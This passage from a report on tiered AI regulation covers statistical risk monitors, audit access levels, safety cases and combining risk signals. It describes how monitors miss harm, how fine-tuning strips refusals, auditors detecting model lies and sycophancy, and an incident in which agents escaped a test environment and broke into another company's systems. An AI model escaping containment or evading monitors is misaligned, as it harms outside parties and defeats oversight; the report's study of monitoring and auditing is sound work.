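where Lₜ is a lower bound on the running risk and U₀ an upper bound on the normal risk. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 sessions before launch and find harm in 20, or 2%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of values between 0 and 1, adds √(ln(1/0.05) ÷ 2,000), or 3.9 percentage points, for 95% confidence. With a tolerance of 3 points, the lower bound on the agent's harm rate would have to pass 8.9% before the alarm sounded. Zhang and colleagues use more refined bounds, but any method has to leave some margin for a small sample.

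An alarm requires strong evidence that the system has become worse, so the absence of one may only mean that there is little evidence of any kind. Moving a system down a tier therefore requires a separate check that an upper bound on its current harm rate is below the lower tier's limit.

A running average is also slow to react after a long good record. Suppose an agent causes harm in 2% of sessions for 200 days and then in 10%. The running average doesn't reach a 5% limit until 120 days after the change, even if the monitor catches every harm. An average over the latest 30 days would reach it in 12 days, but would fluctuate more because it covers fewer sessions. Zhang and colleagues chose the running average because they wanted to detect lasting deterioration rather than a brief bad spell.

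### Why repeated looks need a special test

Ordinary statistical tests are designed to be run once, but a monitor runs them repeatedly. Suppose it checks each day's new sessions with a test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 20 days, an unchanged system has a 64% chance of setting off at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the monitor instead retests the whole growing record every day, the tests overlap and the chance is only about 25%, but it keeps rising as long as monitoring continues. A regulator who acted on every alarm would eventually move almost every system up a tier.

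A test that is valid at any stopping time limits the chance of a false alarm over the entire period, however often anyone looks. One simple way to build it is to divide the 5% among all future looks and give look number t a share of

0.05 ÷ (t × (t + 1))

The first look gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. The shares never total more than 5%, however long monitoring continues. Later looks require stronger evidence, but by then the monitor has more data.

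Podkopaev and Ramdas developed tighter tests of this kind in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021). They also wanted a monitor to ignore harmless changes. For example, a medical chatbot will get more questions about flu in winter, but the monitor should not raise an alarm if the chatbot's answers are as good as before.

### A few checked sessions and many unchecked ones

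These tests require someone to establish which sessions caused harm, and that is expensive. Zhang and colleagues reduce the cost with prediction-powered risk monitoring (PPRM). A second model judges many sessions, people check a few, and the monitor uses the checked ones to correct the judge. In its simplest form,

estimated risk = judge's rate on the unchecked sessions + (true rate − judge's rate) on the checked sessions

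Suppose the judge finds harm in 6% of 1,500 unchecked sessions. People check another 100 sessions and find four harmful ones, while the judge flags seven of the same 100. The corrected estimate is 6% + (4% − 7%) = 3%. This correction makes the estimate right on average even if the judge is poor. A poor judge does make the estimate noisier, but the monitor can use past data to give that judge less weight.

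Zhang and colleagues tested PPRM on a small language model that answered questions from standard benchmarks. At each step, PPRM had one question with a known answer and 15 without. From step 200, the researchers gave the model questions it couldn't answer correctly. The model's true running risk passed the limit at step 280, but PPRM raised the alarm only at about step 500 on average. A monitor that used only the known answers took until about step 530. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, PPRM's average fell to about step 450.

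The second model brought the alarm forward by 30 steps in the first comparison, but most of the delay remained. At 16 questions a step, the model still answered about 3,500 questions between passing the limit and the alarm. The researchers' default settings allow up to a 25% chance of a false alarm. A regulator who plans to suspend systems would want a much lower chance, and so would have to wait longer for each alarm.

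### Alarms within a conversation

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that can interrupt a single harmful answer while the model is still producing it. A separate model, the verifier, scores the output's safety at each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a threshold.

Schirmer and colleagues set the threshold using past outputs labelled safe or unsafe. They pick the highest threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate within a chosen limit. With a limit of 5% and 199 safe outputs, one of their two methods allows at most nine false alarms, because (9 + 1) ÷ 200 = 5%. The extra 1 corrects for the limited sample size. The second method keeps the rate below the limit with high probability instead of on average, so its threshold is more cautious.

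They compared this single-threshold design with monitors that run a sequential hypothesis test, which requires learning how the scores are distributed at every step. The single threshold caught unsafe output about as well and raised alarms earlier. On mathematics problems, it flagged wrong solutions about halfway through.

The verifier seemed to matter more than the statistics. On one dataset, a verifier trained for the task helped the monitor catch nearly all the harmful text. With a general-purpose safety model as the verifier, the monitor caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations in a set of human attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Schirmer and colleagues also tried using the generating model's own confidence in its words, which needs no separate verifier. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, this signal caught around half the wrong solutions, while the external verifier caught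 more than 90%.

Such an alarm is useful for stopping a bad answer, but the number of alarms is a poor measure of an agent's harm rate. Suppose an agent causes harm in 0.5% of its conversations, and the monitor flags 80% of those but also 5% of the safe ones. It will flag about 5.4% of all conversations, and if the harm rate doubles to 1%, that share rises only to about 5.8%, because nearly all the alarms are false. A company that wants the true rate has to check a sample of conversations by hand, including some that the monitor did not flag, and correct the count as PPRM does.

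The guarantee on false alarms also depends on the labelled examples resembling the conversations in deployment. It can fail when the agent or its users change, which is when a regulator most needs it. PPRM does not rely on assumptions about how conditions change, but it needs a constant supply of newly checked sessions.

### The limit of a clean record

Serious harm may be too rare for any of these methods to notice in time. If an agent causes harm in a share p of its sessions, and the sessions are independent, the chance of a clean record over n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible after 3,000 clean sessions, at 95% confidence, is the p for which

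(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 1 in 1,000

An agent with no recorded harm in 3,000 sessions may still cause harm in almost 1 of every 1,000, which is nearly ten harms a day if it handles 10,000 sessions daily. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean sessions, or twice as many if the monitor detects only half of all harms.

How much a rare failure matters depends on its severity. Most offices could tolerate one misfiled email in 1,000 sessions. A $100,000 loss at the same rate averages $100 per session.

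The register of 1,000 agents illustrates both the strength and the drawback of this approach. Suppose each of the 20 dangerous agents causes a recognisable harm once in 1,000 sessions on average, and each of the 980 harmless ones causes a minor harm once in 100,000. The regulator flags every agent with at least one recorded harm.

| Sessions observed per agent | Dangerous agents flagged | Harmless agents flagged | Dangerous share of those flagged |
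|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 | 3 | 64% |
| 3,000 | 19 | 29 | 40% |
| 30,000 | 20 | 254 | 7% |

The regulator misses 15 of the 20 dangerous agents after 300 sessions and only one after 3,000. After 30,000, the list is nearly useless because even safe agents eventually have accidents. A rule based on the number of harms per session avoids this problem. By 30,000 sessions, a dangerous agent has about 30 recorded harms and a safe one usually has none, so a threshold of five would separate the two groups almost perfectly.

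Waiting gives the regulator an excellent signal, but by then the dangerous agents have caused about 600 harms, which the public bears. That may be acceptable for small billing errors, which a company can refund, but it makes little sense for harms that nobody can undo.

The example also favours monitoring because its dangerous agents misbehave fairly often. An agent may belong in the top tier because it would cause a disaster once in a million sessions. After 30,000 sessions, there is a 97% chance that its record would show no disaster.

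A monitor can look for more frequent warning signs instead. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) proposes software that would score every interaction for exposure of sensitive data, false statements, unusual behaviour and actions outside the agent's permitted scope. An agent that often tries to open files it isn't allowed to see would rank as riskier before it did any damage. Nobody has yet tried this design in service. Warning signs are also, again, a proxy for harm, so someone would have to show, perhaps from incident databases, that agents with many warnings go on to cause more of it.

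### A record belongs to one version

An agent's behaviour before an update may reveal little about its behaviour afterwards. If an agent handles 100 sessions a day and rewrites its own instructions every week, each version has at most 700 sessions on record. Even if none of those sessions caused harm, the true harm rate could plausibly be as high as about 1 in 230. A regulator could pool the records of several versions, but only by assuming that the updates didn't change the harm rate.

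Lonkar proposes controls on an agent's updates. The agent may propose any change, but before the change becomes permanent, the operator freezes it and tests it on cases that were not used to develop it. The new version must do clearly better on at least one main goal without doing much worse on any protected ability. It must also pass fixed checks, for example on permissions, and improvement elsewhere cannot make up for failing one. If it passes, the operator first releases it to a small share of the work.

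The tests compare each update's protected abilities with those of a fixed reference version, not the previous version. If each update could be one percentage point worse than the one before, ten updates could make the agent ten points worse without failing a test. When the operator replaces the reference, extra tests limit the total loss over the whole series of updates.

Lonkar tested the statistics only in a simulation and says that a trial on real agents is still needed. The scheme also can't repair damage. An operator can restore an agent's old settings in minutes, but that does not bring back a payment the agent has already sent.

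A cautious rule would return an agent to its original tier after any major update, until the new version had built up a record. Agents that rewrite themselves every week would then rarely move to a lower tier through good behaviour, which seems reasonable because their past behaviour is a poor guide to what they will do next.

### Inferring risk before harm occurs

To avoid waiting for harm, *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) treats risk as a hidden state that a monitor infers from everything a system does, including ordinary interactions in which nothing goes wrong. The monitor observes only the system's inputs and what it does in response, and uses these to estimate how much risk comes from the datasets, from the hardware and from the model.

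CENTRY repeats a cycle of four stages. In the "predict" stage, it assigns probabilities to what the system and its surroundings might do next. The "surprise" stage measures the forecast's error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability CENTRY gave to what actually happened. An event forecast at 50% has a surprise of 0.7, and one forecast at 0.1% has a surprise of 6.9.

In the "explain" stage, CENTRY updates its estimates of the three slow-changing sources of risk and of a fourth, fast-changing state that represents normal variation within an interaction. This separation is meant to keep one odd conversation from being mistaken for a lasting fault. In the "learn" stage, CENTRY adjusts its forecasting model and its intervention policy.

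Each source of risk gets a rating between 0 and 1 and a budget, which is the highest acceptable rating. If the model's rating exceeds its budget, CENTRY can restrict or replace the model. It can do the same with datasets and hardware, as far as the operator allows. A regulator could use the ratings to adjust a system's risk tier continuously.

Banerjee and Raju prove a series of theorems about the framework, and they are candid about the assumptions. One theorem concerns how far the ratings can stay above their budgets in the long run. Let V be the sum of the squared excesses. The theorem assumes that each round of intervention reduces V, on average, by at least a share α, apart from an error of at most ε. In the long run, the expected value of V is then no more than

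ε ÷ α

If α is 0.2 and ε is 0.002, the limit is 0.01, which corresponds to one rating 0.1 above its budget. The result is correct, but it follows largely from the assumption that the interventions reduce the excess. Banerjee and Raju call conditions of this kind strong and want evidence for them in each system.

Another theorem shows that CENTRY's interventions become, on average, about as good as the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight. It applies only if the function that the policy minimises is convex, which roughly means that it has a single valley. Policies built on deep neural networks may not meet this condition. Banerjee and Raju also acknowledge that good average performance doesn't guarantee safety at any given moment.

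The bound on V applies to ratings rather than actual harm, so a dangerous system can stay within all three budgets if the ratings are badly calibrated. An outside observer may also be unable to tell which source a risk comes from. The medication agent might give wrong advice because its training data contained errors or because the model reasons poorly, and the patient would read the same sentence in both cases. The three sources also leave out tools, human oversight and deployment context, though Banerjee and Raju say that others could add them.

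The paper supports CENTRY with these proofs and an illustrative example, but does not list an experiment on a deployed system among its contributions. It is therefore too early to say whether the ratings would rank real agents correctly.

CENTRY can learn to connect behaviour with its causes from a database of past cases in which investigators have evidence of what went wrong. Banerjee and Raju would fill the database from controlled experiments, audits and incident investigations. Although CENTRY monitors each system from the outside, the quality of its explanations would depend on the work of people who had examined some systems internally.

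## The case for full inspection instead of signals

Supporters of full inspection want people to examine a system from the inside rather than infer its danger from outside measurements. They argue that danger depends on how a system's parts work together and how its owner runs it, and that a short list of numbers can't describe either well. Inspectors can also follow up on anything odd they find, including problems that a fixed set of signals doesn't measure.

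In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed version of this view. They want independent auditors to use confidential company information to check the safety and security claims of frontier AI developers. They use "frontier" to mean general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

Pre-training compute is an example of a proxy going wrong, because it misses the increasingly important compute that developers use for later training and for running models. A regulator who uses pre-training compute as a first filter needs other evidence to notice when the filter stops working.

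### What signals leave out

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company or system by one part of it. Even if that part is safe, the conclusion about the whole can be wrong.

One reason to inspect the whole system is that safeguards interact. Suppose a filter stops 99% of fraudulent invoices, and a finance officer working without the filter also catches 99%. If the two fail independently, 1 fraudulent invoice in 10,000 gets through, but if the officer approves whatever the filter has passed, 1 in 100 does. Testing them separately would give the same scores in both cases. Attackers can also split a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts, so that no single conversation looks dangerous.

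The signals can also miss poor security. A company may protect its public product well but leave its models' stored parameters exposed. Someone who steals them can run the model without the safeguards that earned it a good score. At least two frontier companies have already had AI research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues.

Signals also provide little evidence of an organisation's conduct. Managers may press a safety team to test less or sign off early, and a company may publish only its favourable results. It may also run internal models with wider permissions than the product that outsiders test. Auditors can look for these problems in staff interviews and in records of decisions and computing use.

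The hardest harms to catch are those nobody thought to measure. Caputo and colleagues expect advanced AI to create "unknown unknown" risks, and Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically list even the ways people might misuse their systems. Emotional dependence on chatbots is one risk that falls outside the usual categories. Brundage and colleagues include it in their proposed audits, but find that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act covers risks of this kind.

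Inspectors can miss such harms too. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that nobody sees all of a complex system's risks. Internal teams have the deepest technical access, but users and outside researchers often see behaviour that doesn't appear in controlled tests. A good inspection would therefore include users' complaints and incident reports.

### How much access inspectors need

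*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made an early and influential argument for deeper access. It distinguishes four kinds of access.

| Access | What auditors can use | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's inputs and outputs | Run tests and try attacks by hand |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word | Use that information to guide attacks |
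| White-box | Everything inside the model, with the ability to retrain it | Build stronger attacks, study how the model works and look for hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and internal test results | Trace faults to their causes and choose better tests |

The main argument for full inspection is that a black-box auditor, who can only ask questions, may find a failure but can't prove that none exists, because there are far too many possible questions. One example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box auditor can compare the answers a model gives to self-described liberals and conservatives. A white-box auditor can also check whether the model's internal activity contains any trace of the user's politics. If it doesn't, the model has nothing to base political flattery on, which is stronger evidence against sycophancy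 of this kind than any number of balanced answers.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training on a small number of harmful examples can remove almost all of that protection. An auditor who is allowed to retrain a model this way can find out how much dangerous ability it still has.

Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tools on the model remotely, without copying it, or work in secure rooms at the company. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites.

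Later papers qualify the argument for more access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it lets auditors test the system people actually use and avoids some risks of deeper access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access, with white-box access perhaps suited to models that are a step change in capability. It also reports that outside evaluators often still get only black-box access.

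Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested what auditors gain from deeper access to a model. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and measured their performance on three tasks, varying how much of the model's internals each auditor could access, how many queries it could make, and how large it was.

- **Estimating bias.** The auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups. More questions and a larger network helped more than deeper access.
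- **Detecting manipulation.** The auditor had to notice when a developer passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. Deeper access was decisive.
- **Detecting lies.** The auditor judged whether replies from four large language models were lies. Access to the first internal layer was crucial, while more questions and a larger network helped modestly. With kinds of lie that the auditor had not seen in training, deeper access did not always help.

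These results support Casper and colleagues most strongly where someone may be hiding something. They also give a regulator room to negotiate, since a company that refuses deeper access might offer more data or computing power instead. But the models in the bias and manipulation tasks were small classifiers, and the study didn't test what auditors gain from documents or staff interviews. Goyal and colleagues also warn that auditors with better methods might get more from the same resources.

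### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can see how thorough an audit was and what the auditors may have missed.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, plus some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, or any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
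| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Grey-box, safety records and staff interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample, or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, with authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise visits | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

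They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. This weakens the case for inspection in the short run, because auditors at AAL-1 still take much of what a company tells them on trust. These auditors can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but they can't rule out a second, riskier system that the company hasn't mentioned.

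An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse when one of them changes. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year and use software to watch settings that can change overnight.

### A safety case instead of a tier

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power rely on this method. Unlike a tier label, a safety case gives reasons that an inspector can check one at a time.

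The invoice agent that asks an officer to approve payments above $10,000 could have a safety case for its smaller payments. Its owner might claim that the agent can't lose more than $50,000 on them before someone stops it, and support this with three further claims:

1. The payment software allows at most five payments a day without approval, each of up to $10,000. Testers tried to exceed the limits and failed.
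2. An accountant checks every payment the same evening and suspends the agent if one is wrong. The company has records of the checks and of a drill with a false payment.
3. The agent can't change the limits or the accountant's records. Security testers tried to make it do so and failed.

The conclusion follows if all three claims are true, because 5 × $10,000 = $50,000. An inspector who interviews the accountant might learn that she doesn't work at weekends. Payments from Saturday, Sunday and Monday would then go unchecked until Monday evening, and the possible loss would be $150,000. The company could fix this by blocking weekend payments. The inspector could not have found the problem from the agent's tier, because the agent is in ARC's high tier whatever hours the accountant works.

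The company usually writes its own safety case, however, and can leave out unfavorable evidence. Auditors would verify most or all of the case at AAL-2 and everything material in it at AAL-3, but they would still have to look for dangers it doesn't cover. Safety cases are also hard to compare, so a regulator with 1,000 of them would need a way to decide which to read first.

Caputo and colleagues would use safety cases together with tiers. A company could use a safety case to show that its safeguards had brought a system's risk below a tier's threshold. The tier would determine how much the company has to prove in the safety case.

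### How far practice has moved

Outside inspection of frontier companies is still small but growing. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked on it full-time at the end of 2025. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. They knew of no outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture.

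In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to using embedded third-party evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators work inside a company, ideally with at least as much access as its own staff. US regulators already use this approach for the most important banks and for nuclear power plants. The AI companies' pledges are voluntary, though, and long contact with a company can make an evaluator less independent. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators, who see a great deal, with a larger number of outside auditors, who see less but are more independent.

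Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028. The EU's code of practice already commits companies that sign it to independent evaluation, if they can find qualified evaluators. How much these rules achieve will depend on how much access auditors get, which Casper and colleagues found that calls for audits often didn't specify.

One investigation shows how narrow that access can be. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. This was an investigation of one incident, not an audit, but even an AAL-1 auditor would expect to query the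 model.

### The reply from scarcity

Defenders of signals can accept everything inspectors say about the value of looking inside and still ask which systems they will look inside first. In the register of 1,000 agents, the signal with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags 116, including 18 of the 20 dangerous ones. Perfect inspection of those 116 would find all 18, while perfect inspection of 116 agents chosen at random would find about two. (Random inspections may also deter cheating, which this comparison ignores.)

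Inspecting the whole register would find all 20, but it might take too long. Suppose an inspection takes four people three months, or one person-year of work, and 300 qualified people are available. They could inspect the 116 flagged agents in about five months. Inspecting the whole register would take them more than three years, and many of the agents would have changed before anyone reached them.

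Inspectors could save time by looking less closely, but they would then miss more of the dangerous agents. If they recognised only 80%, they would find 16 by inspecting every agent, two fewer than by inspecting the flagged group perfectly. A signal can therefore help inspectors find more dangerous agents by leaving them enough time to inspect the flagged ones properly.

Supporters of inspection can answer that many agents run on the same few models, so one thorough audit of a developer informs decisions about hundreds of products. But Brundage and colleagues exclude companies that only deploy other firms' models and say that those uses need their own checks. An audit of the developer would miss details of a particular deployment, such as the accountant having weekends off.

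### When one missed agent could cause a catastrophe

The two dangerous agents that the signal misses matter little if each would cause only a small loss. Suppose instead that each dangerous agent has an independent 10% chance per year of causing a catastrophe unless inspectors find and stop it.

| Inspection plan | Dangerous agents found | Dangerous agents missed | Chance of a catastrophe within a year |
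|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 0 | 20 | 88% |
| 116 random agents, perfect inspection | 2 | 18 | 85% |
| 116 flagged agents, inspectors recognise 80% | 14 | 6 | 47% |
| All 1,000 agents, inspectors recognise 80% | 16 | 4 | 34% |
| 116 flagged agents, perfect inspection | 18 | 2 | 19% |
| All 1,000 agents, perfect inspection | 20 | 0 | 0% |

Screening followed by perfect inspection cuts the chance of catastrophe from 88% to 19%, far more than random inspection does. But hardly anyone would accept a 19% chance, so the critics are right in this case that the signal alone isn't enough to clear the 884 unflagged agents.

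If each inspection costs $100,000, inspecting the flagged group would cost $11.6 million, or about $640,000 for each dangerous agent found. Inspecting the unflagged group would cost $88.4 million, and it contains only two dangerous agents, so finding each one would cost $44.2 million. That is well worth spending if a dangerous agent would cause $1 billion of harm, but not if it would cause $5 million.

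Regulators rarely need to inspect everything to this standard, because most systems can't cause a catastrophe. They can leave out an agent that only adds up invoices overnight, provided someone has confirmed that it has no other access. The remaining group may be small enough to inspect every system fully. Many false alarms are acceptable in such a group, because an unnecessary inspection does far less harm than a missed catastrophe.

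Even the supporters of inspection use signals to choose this group. Brundage and colleagues identify frontier systems by their scores on general capability benchmarks and suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell worked on both the 2024 paper on black-box access and the 2025 defence of compute thresholds.

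## How much a few signals reveal about risk

The value of extra thresholds for particular risks depends equally on how good their signals are and on whether those signals produce the same errors as the ones already in use.

### Adding a second signal

In the register of 1,000 agents, a signal with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 116 agents, of which 18 are dangerous. Suppose the regulator adds a second signal of equal quality and puts an agent in the top tier only if both signals flag it. If the signals' errors are independent, the second signal flags 90% of the 18 dangerous agents and 10% of the 98 harmless ones. The top tier then contains about 26 agents, 62% of which are dangerous.

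The shorter list contains only 16 of the 20 dangerous agents, so the regulator now misses four instead of two. A regulator more worried about misses than false alarms could flag any agent that trips either signal. That list would include almost all the dangerous agents, but it would contain about 206 agents in total.

If the two signals always agree, the regulator pays for a second measurement but ends up with the same 116 agents under either rule.

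### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a flag should change the regulator's opinion of an agent:

likelihood ratio of a flag = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

The signal's likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, because dangerous agents trip it nine times as often as harmless ones do. Before any test, the odds that an agent is dangerous are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. If the signal flags the agent, the regulator multiplies these odds by 9, which raises them to 9 to 49, a 16% chance. A second, independent flag raises them to 81 to 49, a 62% chance.

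The absence of a flag also has a ratio, (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, which is one-ninth here. If one signal flags an agent and the other doesn't, the two results cancel out and the chance returns to 2%.

Very different signals can be compared by their likelihood ratios, the share of dangerous agents each signal flags divided by the share of harmless agents it flags. In the invented figures for this register, the compute threshold flagged 16 of the 20 dangerous agents and 684 of the 980 harmless ones, a ratio of 1.1. The question about irreversible actions flagged 14 dangerous agents and 106 harmless ones, a ratio of 6.5. Real signals may rank differently, but a regulator could compare them in the same way.

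The ratios also show why rare dangers are hard to find with a few signals. If only 1 agent in 10,000 were dangerous, an agent flagged by four independent signals, each with a ratio of 9, would have only a 40% chance of being dangerous. A third of the dangerous agents would go unflagged by at least one of the four signals.

### Signals that share their mistakes

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals' errors are independent. Two good signals will often agree anyway, because both respond to danger. Their agreement is a problem when both flag the same harmless agents or miss the same dangerous ones.

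The table shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of the second signal. The correlation is between the two signals' results, calculated separately for dangerous and harmless agents.

| Correlation of errors | Agents flagged by both | Dangerous agents among them | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 16 | 62% |
| 0.2 | 44 | 17 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 71 | 17 | 24% |
| 1 | 116 | 18 | 16% |

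If the two signals have a correlation of 0.5, the second flags 95% of the dangerous agents that the first flagged, but also 55% of the harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio among these agents is 0.95 ÷ 0.55 = 1.7, compared with 9 if the regulator used it alone.

A worse signal of a different kind can therefore be more useful. Suppose the regulator replaces the second signal with one that has the same sensitivity but a specificity of only 70%, and so raises three times as many false alarms. If its errors are independent, both signals flag about 46 agents, of which 36% are dangerous. That is a higher share than two excellent signals with a correlation of 0.5 would give.

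Many popular signals of AI risk probably share errors. A harmless tool that summarises newspapers can run on a very capable model, and it would then be flagged by a compute threshold, a knowledge test and a coding test, all because of the model's capability. Adding a third benchmark would do little to show that the tool is harmless. Checking its permissions could help, because the firm that deployed it chooses them.

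Several signals can miss the same dangerous agent. Signals based on size, general test scores and irreversible actions would all miss an agent that gives patients wrong advice about their medication, because none of them measures the quality of medical advice. The calculation that two signals together will catch almost every dangerous agent assumes that they do not both miss the same kind of agent.

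### A general score and a particular danger

The main argument for using one general score is that benchmarks correlate strongly with each other. But even if hacking ability has a correlation of 0.9 with the general score, models with the same general score will still differ in hacking ability, with a standard deviation 44% as large as the one for all models (√(1 − 0.9²)).

Two models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, provided a real test of the argument. In May, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that both were far better at hacking than it had forecast.

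AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of cyber tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by the time a human expert would need. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of these tasks was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

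AISI could not measure by how much, because its test was too easy for them. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. AISI had also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable with those of older models, so the models can probably do more than it measured. However, experts had timed only a little over a third of the tasks, and AISI used estimates for the rest. AISI is unsure whether the two models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

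GPT-5.5 was in line with the trend on Epoch AI's general index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The trend line is at 160.1 for 23 April 2026, the day GPT-5.5 came out, with a 90% prediction interval from 157.2 to 164.8. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, and its more expensive version, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.7. Epoch's fit includes the Pro version's score, which pulls the line slightly towards it, but excludes the standard version's score.

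Any sensible cut-off on the general score would have put GPT-5.5 in the top tier, along with GPT-5.5 Pro, the only model in Epoch's table up to that day that scored higher. But the regulator would have missed the reason to worry about them. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 158.6 seven weeks earlier, so someone who read only the index would have seen no need for new protection against hacking when GPT-5.5 arrived.

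Mythos Preview is a less clear case because it does not appear in Epoch's table, so the public index cannot be used to tell whether it was on trend. Anthropic also keeps an internal version of the index. According to the model's system card (Anthropic, 2026), Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the earlier trend on that version. That trend was rising by 13.6 points a year, so the lead was about five months.

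Epoch AI also combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a separate index, most of them testing whether a model can build working attacks. Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of trend on this index. Its cyber and general leads come from different data and different sets of models, so the difference between them means little. Together, they suggest that Mythos Preview was a large step forward in general and not only in hacking. A regulator with access to Anthropic's figures could have noticed the model from its general score.

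Some signs suggest that the change mattered outside tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after Mythos. But because people disclose vulnerabilities so that others can fix them, the spike is evidence of greater ability and not of greater harm.

The GPT-5.5 result is the better evidence against relying on one score, though it covers only one model and one kind of danger. It supports using a general score to choose which models to test, then testing those models separately for each serious danger. A cyber test is worth running because its result can differ from what the general score would predict.

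### How CORTEX combines its ratings

A regulator can combine several signals into one number. *Recursive Governance* combines three ratings, and *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) combines seven. *CORTEX* sets out a scoring scheme for 29 kinds of failure in AI systems, such as leaks of personal data, discriminatory decisions and missing audit trails. A company scores each kind of failure for a particular type of system.

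The calculation has five layers. The first combines a likelihood rating L from 0 to 5 with an impact rating I, usually from 1 to 5:

U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I ÷ 25)

The likelihood rating is based on the number of incidents of that kind in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI. The impact rating depends on the type of harm, so a leak of personal data scores 5 and a false statement scores 3.

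The next three layers add five ratings between 0 and 1 for the system and its surroundings. The composite score is a weighted average of U and these five ratings.

| Component | What raises it | Weight | Value for a public chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core (U) | Frequent incidents and severe harm | 0.35 | Depends on the failure |
| Context | Sensitive users, such as children or patients | 0.15 | 0.70 |
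| Governance | Stricter legal or organisational oversight | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Technical surface | Exposure to attack, instability or bias | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Environment | Public or cross-border access | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Residual risk | Missing or weak safeguards | 0.15 | 0.60 |

False statements by a chat assistant have a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 3, so U is 1 − e^(−1.44) = 0.763. U has a weight of 0.35 and the other five components contribute 0.4375 in total, so the score is 0.35 × 0.763 + 0.4375 = 0.705, just above the 0.70 threshold for the "High" tier. "Critical" starts at 0.85, "Moderate" at 0.50 and "Low" at 0.30, and scores below 0.30 are "Minimal".

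In the fifth layer, a simulation varies the ratings at random and recalculates the score many times. For discriminatory decisions, the score is 0.770, and 90% of the simulated scores are at or below 0.783. The simulation assumes each rating is nearly right and never changes the weights, so the results could hardly vary much, and their narrow range is not evidence that the score is accurate.

*CORTEX* brings together considerations that other schemes leave out, and anyone can reproduce its scores. But working through the arithmetic reveals several problems.

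A public chat assistant cannot reach the bottom tier or the top tier, "Critical", unless someone changes its five fixed ratings. With those ratings, every failure scores at least 0.438, even one with a likelihood of zero, and none scores above 0.770, however severe and common it is.

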